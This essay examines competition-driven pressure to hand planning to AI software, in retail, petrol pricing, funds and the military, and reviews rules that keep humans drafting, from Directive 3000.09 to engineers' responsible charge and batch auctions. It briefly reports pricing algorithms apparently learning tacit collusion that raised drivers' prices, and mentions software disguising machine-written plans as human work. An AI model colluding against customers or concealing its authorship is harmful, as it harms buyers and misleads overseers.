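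Amazon's buyers did have a rival inside the company, its marketplace, where independent merchants list and price their own goods. By 2015 the merchants were selling more than the retail team, and one person familiar with the finances told Bloomberg that the marketplace had an operating margin of 10%, against 5% for retail. Staff recalled that one marketplace employee could produce more growth than a team of 15 in retail. But the merchants bear the cost of unsold stock, so the comparison doesn't show that software plans better than people. The merchants also decide what to stock, which means some of the human planning had moved outside Amazon.

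Walmart and Target, two of Amazon's competitors, were spending heavily to catch up with it in 2018. Both were automating, so neither shows what happens to a firm that doesn't. Even if a smaller retailer with human buyers had lost customers to Amazon in those years, the cause could have been Amazon's enormous range of products or its fast delivery.

### Petrol stations in Germany

The best measurements of what happens to a firm that doesn't automate when its rivals do come from German petrol stations. Software that learns to set prices became widely available to them in 2017. Stations must by law report every price change to the authorities, so researchers could track each station's prices before and after its rivals automated.

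Because nobody publishes a list of the stations that use the software, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, inferred adoption from sudden changes in each station's behavior. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of three things shifted within four weeks: how often it changed its price, how large the changes were and how quickly it reacted to a rival. After such a shift, stations typically changed their prices nine times a day instead of six and reacted to rivals in 54 minutes instead of 64. A 54-minute reaction is still slow for software, so the method may have picked up some stations that had changed their pricing for other reasons.

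Stations that buy software may also be better run or face different competition. To account for this, Assad and colleagues predicted each station's adoption of the software from the share of its brand's other stations that had adopted it. A brand's head office may help pay for the software at all its stations, and its decision shouldn't depend on conditions at any one of them.

Adopters' margins rose by about 9% on average. Average margins did not change significantly at stations with no competitor in their postcode, which suggests that the software raised margins mainly by affecting competition, rather than by forecasting costs or demand better.

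In areas with exactly two stations, Assad and colleagues compared margins when neither, one or both stations automated. When both did, the average margin rose by 3.2 cents a litre, or 38%. When only one did, the average margin did not change significantly, and the station that had not automated saw no significant change in its own margins or prices. These results don't seem to fit either the model in which a slow firm gains from a faster rival or the idea that a firm that holds out quickly suffers.

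The higher margins appeared mostly a year or more after both stations had adopted the programs. By then, each station was more likely to follow a rival's price cut within five minutes, and the more expensive station was less likely to undercut the cheaper one. Assad and colleagues think the programs had learned that undercutting is unprofitable when the rival immediately follows. They know of no direct evidence that the companies agreed to do this.

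Later versions of the research used somewhat different methods and reached the same main result. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Clark and Ershov (2023) put the average gain in margins at about 15%, rising to almost 40% in areas with two or three stations where all of them adopted. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) confirm in the final article that margins in areas of this size rose only if every station adopted.

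The finding about lone adopters is uncertain. In the 2020 version, the 95% confidence interval for the change in average margin when only one station adopts runs from a fall of about 28% to a rise of about 9%. The data also include prices but not litres sold, so they can't show whether a holdout kept its margin but lost customers. The 38% estimate also has a wide confidence interval, from about 10% to 66%, because both stations adopted in only about 100 of nearly 1,300 two-station areas.

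If the estimates are right, a station that keeps setting its own prices loses nothing measurable when its rival automates, but it misses the gain it could have had by automating too. A station owner who knew this would have a good reason to buy the software, but out of a desire to charge drivers more rather than a fear of going out of business. This pressure differs from that in the prisoner's dilemma, where a holdout has to automate to limit its losses. The pressure on stations may also be easier for a government to remove, because customers would be better off if some stations did not automate.

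Pricing is also a small part of a business plan. An owner who hands it to software can still plan the opening hours, staffing and stock.

### Fund managers and funds that follow rules

An investment fund's plan is its list of what to buy and sell. In a discretionary fund, a manager chooses what goes on the list, while in a systematic fund it is generated by rules or a computer model. Investors can see the results of both kinds of fund and move their money, so a fund that still relies on managers and plans badly should lose customers sooner than a shop would.

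In *Man vs. Machine* (2017), Harvey, Rattray and colleagues compared hedge funds run by human managers with those run by models, using returns from 1996 to 2014. After adjusting for risk, they found that the two kinds performed about equally well. A fund could therefore keep its human managers in those years without falling behind. Most of the researchers worked for Man Group, which sells both kinds, so they had no obvious reason to favour one. However, the comparison ends long before today's AI models, and it covers models that people had designed and could change.

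Human managers have had much more trouble competing with index funds, which simply buy the shares on a published list and charge very little because they need no one to choose them. Suppose shares return 6% a year before fees, an index fund charges 0.1%, and a human manager who picks equally good shares charges 0.8%. After 20 years, an investor with the human manager has about 12% less. The firm that keeps human managers loses customers even though its plans are just as good, because they cost more to draft.

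Clients may accept a hedge fund's high fees if they expect something an index can't offer. The fees are harder to justify if the fund invests in large, well-known companies. Similarly, the cost of drafting plans may matter more than their quality in other businesses where customers can easily compare prices and see little difference between products.

### Fear of falling behind in 2026

These cases all began before the current generation of AI, which can draft many more kinds of plan. Surveys from 2026 show how much pressure executives feel from it and give some idea of how AI has affected profits so far.

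AI's effect on profits is still limited. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,719 people for the consultancy McKinsey in May and June. It found that 37% said AI had contributed to their organisation's operating profit, about the same share as a year earlier. Only 6% credited AI with at least 5% of operating profit and described its effect as significant. BusinessWorld's *For CEOs this 2026* (2026) reports that in PwC's 2026 survey, 33% of chief executives had seen lower costs or higher revenue from AI and 56% had seen no significant benefit.

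Even the successful companies may not threaten a holdout much yet. If a company's operating profit is 10% of its sales, and 5% of that profit comes from AI, the gain is 0.5% of sales, which would let it cut prices by 0.5% if it used the whole gain. Few customers would leave a competitor for that, although some companies in the 6% will have gained more, and better quality might attract customers whom a small price cut would not.

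Planning may be among the areas where AI helps most. Tinkoff and colleagues found that respondents most often reported lower costs in supply chain management, service operations and manufacturing. Supply chain management includes much of the forecasting and ordering that Amazon automated.

Executives' worries are much more widespread than these gains. BizTechReports' *CEO confidence in revenue outlook hits five-year low* (2026) reports that 42% of the 4,454 chief executives in the PwC survey worried most about whether they were transforming fast enough to keep up with technology. In a survey of 900 chief executives reported in Tech Observer's *78% of Global CEOs Fear AI Failures Could Cost Them Their Jobs*, 56% thought their competitors had stronger AI strategies. They could be right if each industry has a few clear leaders, but many may be overestimating the competition because they see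 their own company's failed projects and mostly hear about their rivals' successes. Cisco's *How CEOs see AI in 2026* reports that 65% of 2,500 chief executives feared missing opportunities because they had invested too little.

Some of the organisations behind these surveys sell products that the worried executives might buy. Cisco sells network equipment, and Dataiku, which ran the survey of 900, sells AI software. The questions are also about AI in general, so an executive might be thinking of customer service or programming rather than planning.

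*As AI Investments Surge, CEOs Take the Lead* (2026), a survey by the consultancy BCG, comes closest to separating fear from expected gain. In it, 640 chief executives chose the statement that best described how they felt about investing in AI. The table shows the share who were confident it would pay off and the share who felt pressured to act or risk falling behind.

| Chief executives in | Confident it will pay off | Pressured to act |
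|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 44% | 26% |
| United States | 52% | 23% |
| France, Germany, Italy and Spain | 61% | 19% |
| Middle East and Africa | 63% | 15% |
| Japan | 70% | 20% |
| Greater China | 73% | 8% |
| India | 76% | 3% |

In every region, more people chose confidence than pressure, so fear of rivals does not seem to be most executives' main reason for investing. Each person could pick only one answer, though, and executives who chose confidence may also worry about rivals. Some of the regional groups are small, too.

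In the same survey, 94% of companies said they would keep investing even if AI did not pay off in 2026. This could reflect fear, since a company that invests only for profit might be expected to cut back when there is none, but it could also reflect patience. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, surveyed nearly 750 American finance executives, who thought AI had raised output per worker by 1.8% on average in 2025. The changes in revenue and staffing that they attributed to AI implied a gain of only 0.6%, but they expected this to reach 1.8% in 2026. If they are right, the financial gains come about a year after the improvement in productivity.

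Executives also have personal reasons to automate when their rivals do. According to the World Economic Forum's *CEOs are all in on AI but anxieties remain* (2026), half of chief executives think their job depends on getting AI right. More than half of other executives think the chief executive or the board should resign if the company loses market share because of a poor AI strategy. A chief executive may find it easier to explain automating alongside everyone else and gaining nothing than being the only one who didn't automate. But 78% of the chief executives in the Dataiku survey thought they could lose their job over a failed AI project.

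None of these surveys reports how many companies have lost sales to a rival because the rival planned with AI. Baslandze and colleagues asked companies to rate nine reasons for investing. Companies rated more efficient production highest, followed by better decisions and higher labour productivity, and rated reducing labour costs well below these. None of the nine reasons mentioned competitors, so the results can't show how many companies invested because of them. Among companies that had not invested in 2025, 42% thought the technology was too immature, 36% cited untrained staff and 36% cited privacy. They were mostly waiting for better tools or better-prepared staff, which suggests many will not hold out for long.

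The executives' plans implied that the share of companies investing in AI would rise from 59% in 2025 to 85% in 2026. The median company expected to spend only $35,000, which might pay for some subscriptions and training but not for a system that takes over its planning. Kosakow and Waddell (2026), in *Firms and Artificial Intelligence*, found a similar pattern in the Richmond Federal Reserve's region. Seventy percent of firms gave their staff AI tools, which people used for work such as drafting text and analysing data. Fewer firms used AI in operations, for example to decide how much stock to hold.

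Fear of falling behind can therefore lead a company to buy AI without changing who drafts its plans. The pressure on its planners would increase if the gains executives expect for 2026 continued. A firm that fell 1.8% further behind its rivals in productivity every year would have about 70% of their output per worker after 20 years. It could avoid much of that loss by automating other work and keeping its human planners, unless most of its rivals' gains came from planning.

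## Agreements and laws that would keep humans drafting

An army or firm that would fall too far behind if it alone kept human drafters might keep them if its rivals had to do the same. Competitors can agree to this among themselves (coordinated retention), or a government can require it (mandated retention). Governments and professions have already written many rules about people and machines, but most deal with who approves a decision or uses a weapon, and only a few affect who writes the plan.

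### Rules that keep a human in control

The US military's best-known rule of this kind is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. It requires autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not cover planning software such as Thunderforge, because such software is not a weapon.

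Even so, the directive relies on human planning more than its wording suggests. According to the Congressional Research Service, which advises American legislators, the United States explained at UN talks in 2018 that the phrase requires people to be broadly involved in deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, but not to control it by hand. A plan of attack settles most of those questions. If software writes the plan and an officer approves it in two minutes, the force may comply with the directive while people supply little of the judgment it depends on.

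The directive binds only the American military, which checks its own compliance. It is also not a statute, so the board that the January 2026 memorandum set up could waive it. A drafting rule would last longer if Congress made it law.

Agreements between rivals have so far been much vaguer. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, but software could draft every option a president chooses from without breaking that agreement. American planners prepare these options long in advance, and a president who believed missiles were on their way would have only minutes to choose one.

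Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed military AI again in Shenzhen in November 2026. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". Under that wording, the human could draft the plan, approve it or only pass on the order. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the agreement will work. China's account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), says Xi wants AI to remain under human control but doesn't mention an agreement on military decisions.

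Bessent added that the agreement had nothing to do with the competition between the two countries. He may be right, because both could honour it and still race to automate their drafting.

An arrangement from two months earlier might help more. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) reports that the two governments agreed to hold regular talks on AI and to open a communication channel for AI incidents. In a stag hunt, each side would keep its human drafters if it trusted the other to do the same. An official who can ask about an alarming claim, such as that the Chinese system does two days' planning in 48 seconds, may be less quick to assume the worst, though a reassuring answer is of little use if nobody can check it.

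### Wider agreements, weaker commitments

A series of international summits called REAIM, for "responsible AI in the military domain", has produced three voluntary documents. The United States endorsed the first two, from The Hague in 2023 and Seoul in 2024, while China endorsed only the first. Only 35 of the 85 countries at the A Coruña summit in February 2026 endorsed the third, and neither the United States nor China was among them. The Seoul document calls for "appropriate" human involvement in military AI and holds people responsible for its effects. A country could meet that standard by having a named officer approve each machine-written plan.

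The UN has the same trouble getting the strongest military powers to take part, and General Assembly resolutions of this kind do not bind states. In December 2025 the Assembly voted by 167 to 5 to hold informal talks on military AI, with the United States and Russia voting against, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. It also voted by 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, to demand human control over nuclear command systems. The United States, Russia, Britain and France voted against. The three Western countries had promised in 2022 to keep people in control of nuclear decisions, so they may have objected to the text rather than the principle.

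The informal talks in Geneva in June 2026 came closer to the question of drafting than most diplomacy has. Klare (2026) reports in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* that delegates discussed software that recommends courses of action to commanders, and many worried that it leaves less time for human judgment. They considered measures ranging from a binding ban on AI in targeting systems to a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions involved in killing people. Russia opposed anything binding, and the United States did not attend.

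Separate talks on autonomous weapons are further along. Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that nearly 130 countries agreed on a definition of such weapons in September 2026. In November they gave themselves until 2028 to work out a possible accord but did not commit to binding rules, according to the Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). These talks run by consensus, so any one country can block a treaty. Even a treaty might not help human drafters much. The Assembly's latest resolution on these weapons, as the campaign group Stop Killer Robots quotes it, stresses the role of humans "in the use of force". A raid that software planned and human pilots carried out would involve no autonomous weapon.

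GCSP's *AI in the Military Domain* (2026), from a security policy centre in Geneva, describes a patchwork of initiatives and great powers reluctant to make rules together. Those powers have shown some interest, though, as all five major nuclear powers have helped fund a new UN research centre on AI and security, according to ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026). The centre is working on voluntary guidelines for the companies that build military AI. Even voluntary guidelines could affect who drafts plans, because these companies decide whether a planning tool starts by writing a plan or by asking the officer for one.

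Britain wants the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States, China and Russia, to agree a "Manchester Compact" during its presidency in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four aims. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers should report risks and incidents, independent experts should check developers' work, and AI should serve the public good. The independent checks go further than the US–China statements, but they apply to developers, so an army or retailer that used an approved model to write all its plans would comply. Britain is unlikely to fill the gap with its own law soon, because it is putting international agreement first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as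 Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump rejected global regulation of AI on the day he met Xi.

The EU's AI Act is binding and will require that people can oversee and override high-risk AI systems. But it exempts military systems, and its list of high-risk uses does not include ordinary business planning.

### Engineers who must direct the design

Professional engineers have dealt with a version of this problem for much longer. In the United States, plans for a bridge or public building normally need a licensed engineer's seal. An engineer could make easy money by sealing drawings someone else produced, a practice known as plan stamping. State laws and professional codes therefore allow engineers to seal only work they did themselves or that others did under their "responsible charge".

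The US National Society of Professional Engineers says in its position statement on responsible charge that the engineer must take part from conception to completion, and that reviewing documents after somebody else has prepared them is not enough. This is almost exactly the difference between drafting a plan and approving one, and the rule requires the engineer's role to be closer to drafting.

Responsible charge does not require the engineer to draw every line. Junior staff can do much of the work if the engineer directs them and makes or supervises the decisions, so an engineer may be able to direct software in the same way. In 2024 the society's ethics board considered a hypothetical case in which an engineer used AI tools to generate design documents and reviewed the documents only quickly. They contained misaligned dimensions and left out required safety features. The board accepted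 that engineers may use such tools, but found that this engineer had not kept responsible charge of the design.

A military version of the rule would let a brigade's officers write the concept for an attack and have a program like CADET work out the details. They could not simply pick one of three attacks the program had generated.

California's regulations include a practical test of who was in charge. The engineer who signs must be able to answer questions from equally qualified engineers about the decisions in the project. The answers must show that the engineer made those decisions and knew enough to do so, but they don't have to prove that the decisions were the best ones. Someone who had studied a machine's plan very closely might pass this test dishonestly, but they would also have gained much of the understanding that is a reason for keeping human drafters, so the cheating would do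 less harm.

Licensing boards seldom ask such questions until someone complains, which may happen only after something has gone wrong. But their penalty is strong, because an engineer who loses a licence can no longer make a living in the profession. The basic rule is also easy to enforce, because a building department can refuse plans that have no seal.

The responsible charge rule protects human drafting mainly where the law already requires a licensed engineer. Most states let manufacturers' own engineers work without a licence, so the designer of a car or a washing machine may never need an engineer's seal.

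### Writers who must get the credit

In 2023, Hollywood's screenwriters won rules on the use of AI in drafting by striking for 148 days. Under the agreement between the Writers Guild of America and the studios, a studio cannot require a writer to use AI, and it must tell the writer if any material it provides was generated by AI. A writer may choose to use AI if the studio consents. AI-generated text doesn't count as literary or source material, so a studio can't reduce a writer's credit because it hired them to improve an AI-generated script.

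The agreement allows machine drafts but makes them less useful to a studio, because the human writer is still treated as the first writer. An army could do something similar by judging officers' performance only on the plans they wrote themselves, which would give them a reason to keep writing some.

Writers can enforce the rule against studios fairly well, because they see the material studios give them and the guild can take a dispute to arbitration. A writer who uses a chatbot at home without permission is much harder to catch. Writers compete for work, and one who drafts twice as fast can take more of it, so some of the pressure to automate comes from writers themselves.

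The protection also depends on the writers' bargaining power. The 2023 agreement ran until 1 May 2026, and the guild then had to negotiate a new one. As software gets better at writing scripts, a strike may cost the studios less and the next agreement may be harder to win.

The table compares these rules with the ones about human control.

| Rule | What it protects | Whom it covers | How anyone would find a breach |
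|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Human judgment over weapons | The US military | Internal reviews |
| US–China statements, 2024 and 2026 | Mainly the approver | The two governments | No public method |
| REAIM documents | Mainly the approver | Countries that endorse them | No inspections |
| Manchester Compact (proposed) | The ability to step in | G20 countries, if they agree | Independent experts check developers |
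| Responsible charge | Control of the design from the start | Licensed engineers | Complaints and questioning |
| Writers' agreement | The drafter's credit and freedom to refuse AI | Studios that sign it | Disclosure and arbitration |

### Why it helps to bind everyone

A firm that pays for human drafters is at a disadvantage only if its competitors don't. In the earlier example where planning by hand raised a firm's costs, two firms each earned 1 whether both used human planners or both automated.

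A rule that covers every firm removes the disadvantage of keeping human drafters, and customers pay for it through higher prices. That may be worthwhile for a bridge, where a mistake can kill people who had no say in the design, but it is harder to defend for televisions. In the example, customers buy just as much at the higher price, but in most real markets some would buy less, so the firms would lose sales too.

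Each firm would still be tempted to break the rule, because automating in secret would raise its profit by 0.21, to 1.21. To deter this, the expected penalty has to exceed 0.21. If inspectors catch half of all breaches, a fine of more than 0.42 is enough. If they catch one in ten, the fine has to exceed 2.1, or nearly two periods' profit for the cheat. If they catch one in a hundred, it has to exceed 21, which the firm probably couldn't pay. Withdrawing a firm's licence can work where no realistic fine would, but not if inspectors almost never catch cheats.

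### Taking away the reward for speed

Another approach lets people use any planning tool but changes the competition so that being first is no longer an advantage. The best-studied example is high-frequency trading, in which computers buy and sell shares within millionths of a second.

Most stock exchanges process orders one at a time, in the order they arrive. Suppose a trading firm is offering a share for £10.00 when news arrives that makes it worth £10.05. The firm rushes to withdraw its offer while others rush to accept it, and whoever's message arrives first gains or saves 5p.

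Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2022), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, measured these races using the London Stock Exchange's records for 43 trading days in 2015. The records include the messages that arrived too late, which ordinary trading data omit. The average share in the FTSE 100, the index of Britain's largest listed companies, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. The most common margin of victory was between 5 and 10 millionths of a second. A typical race was worth about £2, but races accounted for roughly a fifth of all trading.

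Aquilina and colleagues estimated that the races cost £42 for every £1 million traded. Ending them would cut investors' trading costs by about 17%. If other countries' stock markets are similar, the races cost investors around $5 billion a year worldwide.

The reward for being fastest does not disappear as competitors get faster. In *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015) studied brief price differences between Chicago and New York. A typical one lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and only 7 by 2011, but the profit from each stayed about the same. One company spent about $300 million on a straighter cable between the cities to save 3 milliseconds. The traders were in something like a prisoner's dilemma, since each had to pay for more speed just to keep its place.

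Budish and colleagues proposed frequent batch auctions as a remedy. The exchange would collect orders for a short period, such as a tenth of a second, and match them all at a single price. When news arrives that the £10.00 share is worth £10.05, several traders send bids in the same batch. They can no longer win by being first, so they have to bid more, and the price rises towards £10.05. A trader who is 5 millionths of a second faster gains an advantage only if the news comes in the last 5 millionths of a second of the batch, which happens about one time in 20,000.

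Few exchanges have replaced continuous trading with frequent auctions. The exchange operator Cboe has run short auctions in Europe since 2015, but alongside its continuous market. IEX, an American exchange, delays incoming orders by 350 millionths of a second so that it can update some prices before fast traders can exploit them. Taiwan's exchange switched in 2020 from auctions every few seconds to continuous trading. Budish, Lee and Shim argue in *A Theory of Stock Exchange Competition and Innovation* that exchanges have little reason to end competition on speed, because they make money by selling fast connections and data to the traders who compete. If they are right, a regulator would have to impose the change.

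### Longer intervals for people

Batching decisions every tenth of a second would end a race between machines, but it wouldn't bring people back, because the interval has to be long compared with the time people need. Suppose a human planner needs 19 minutes, a machine needs 1, and news can arrive at any moment. If every firm must commit to its plan once an hour, about 30% of the time news will arrive too late for the human planner to use but early enough for the machine. If firms commit once a day, that falls to about 1%.

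Some governments already restrict when petrol stations can change their prices, although not to protect human planners. Stations in Western Australia must announce each day's price the afternoon before and keep it for 24 hours. Stations in Austria may raise prices only once a day. A station manager could easily set prices by hand under either rule, because a competitor's software can't respond within minutes.

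A slower market is not always better for customers. Byrne and de Roos (2019), in *Learning to Coordinate*, found that petrol stations in Perth gradually learned to coordinate price rises by following BP's lead, and their margins grew. Publishing every price in advance probably made this easier. Slowing competition protects human drafters only where speed is their main disadvantage, because it does nothing about machines that write better or cheaper plans.

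Treaties have sometimes given leaders more time to decide, though no institution can make both sides in a war wait the way a stock exchange can make traders wait. Some American missiles in West Germany in the 1980s could have reached Soviet targets in roughly ten minutes, while a missile from the United States takes about thirty. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Inspectors could check compliance by counting missiles and launchers, without knowing either side's plans. The treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew, accusing Russia of breaking it.

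A buffer zone between armies also reduces the advantage of fast drafting before a war. If a force has to travel 300 kilometres at 20 kilometres an hour before it can attack, the journey takes 15 hours, and saving 18 minutes on the plan shortens the whole operation by about 2%. The distance also leaves time to negotiate. It does little once the armies meet, when the speed argument for machine drafting is strongest.

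### Proving who wrote the plan

A finished plan rarely shows who drafted it. An officer can copy out a machine's plan by hand, and a program can write in an officer's style and add a few spelling mistakes, as CADET's testers did. Records of earlier drafts are better evidence than the final text, but a program can fabricate those too.

An organisation has more options for checking what its own people do. It can lock the AI tool until a planner submits a human draft, then let the tool criticise it. This also prevents the planner from staying too close to a machine's version. Someone could still consult another chatbot on a phone, so a headquarters might combine the lock with the kind of questioning California uses for engineers.

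Hostile states can't inspect how each other's plans are drafted, because the inspector would learn the plan. They might look for outward signs instead. If an army responds to a surprise with detailed new orders within seconds, either software wrote them or the army had prepared for that situation in advance. Observers at an exercise could introduce an unexpected event and time the response. A state that was cheating could delay its orders to look human, but it would give up the advantage of speed and keep only any advantage in quality.

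Agreements are harder to sustain when breaches take longer to discover. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, where each side noticed a breach after one round, cooperation could last if each round had at least a 50% chance of being followed by another. If a breach stays hidden for five rounds, that chance has to be at least about 87%, and for ten rounds about 93%. Rivals who expect a war soon could hardly rely on an agreement whose breaches stay hidden that long.

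### Humans who only sign

A person can also sign a machine's plan after a quick look, honestly believing that was enough. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish describes how people who had little control over an automated system can be blamed when it fails, much as the front of a car absorbs a crash. A rule that requires only a signature could leave officers answering for plans they barely influenced.

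Making the signer liable gives that person a reason to check the plan, but checking takes time, and a commander in a hurry may prefer an officer who signs quickly. A rule about drafting has to specify which part of the plan a person must write, and when. A rule that says "a human must write the concept before seeing any machine-written option" is much harder to satisfy with an empty gesture than one that says "a human must be involved".

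A rule that people must draft first may lead to more deaths if machines come to write clearly better concepts. A military could reduce that risk by letting the commander compare the human draft with a machine's version afterwards, but under pressure the commander may come to choose the machine's version nearly every time.

### Competition law

Firms can't simply promise each other to keep their human planners, because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. The EU's founding treaty explicitly lists agreements that limit "technical development" among those it restricts. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete by cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler escaped a fine by revealing the arrangement. A regulator could view an agreement among retailers not to use planning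 software in much the same way.

The pact may violate antitrust law even if its members argue that it protects the public. American engineers once had a professional rule against competing on price, which they defended by arguing that cheap engineering would be dangerous. The Supreme Court rejected that defence in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), holding that it amounted to an argument against competition itself.

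There are lawful ways to reach the same result. A legislature can pass the rule, as states do when they require an engineer's seal. American law also lets a union bargain with a group of employers over working conditions, which is how the studios could all accept the same limits on AI. A large customer, such as a government buying a new hospital, can also require human drafting in its contract, so every bidder faces the same cost without any agreement between them.

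Legislators have reason to be suspicious of requests for a law requiring human planners, because professions also use licensing to keep out cheaper competitors. Human planners would benefit from such a law whether or not it produced better plans. A state would need evidence that machine drafting harms people other than the planners, and would have to keep reviewing that evidence as the software improved.

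### Rivals outside the agreement

Even a well-enforced rule can fail if a strong competitor never accepts it, because an outsider that automates drafting gains an advantage over every state that complies.

In business, a government can largely remove the competitive pressure to drop human drafting by applying a human-drafting rule to what firms sell in its territory, wherever they are based. A foreign company that designs a bridge in Ohio still needs a licensed engineer's seal. This approach works poorly when customers can't tell how a firm plans, as with an online shop that orders its stock from an office abroad.

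States can include an escape clause in an agreement to keep humans drafting plans. In 1936 Britain, France and the United States agreed to limit new battleships' guns to 14 inches, with a clause that raised the limit to 16 if Japan or Italy failed to sign by April 1937. Japan refused and the limit rose, but Britain had not been able to wait and built its next class of battleships with 14-inch guns. An escape clause reassures states that they won't be stuck with a handicap for long, though it may come too late for whoever complied first. Installing planning software takes far less time than building a battleship's guns, so a state that had kept the software ready could recover faster, but its rivals might then suspect that it was already using the software.

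Agreements would most safely begin with the plans where a state that stayed out or cheated would gain least. Speed matters little in drafting a campaign plan or a set of nuclear options, and a bad one could be disastrous for the side that wrote it. Rival states could agree that people must write the concept for those plans, while still letting a brigade under attack use whatever works. A state that cheated might produce a better campaign plan, but it would not gain the sudden lead that makes a rival afraid to wait.
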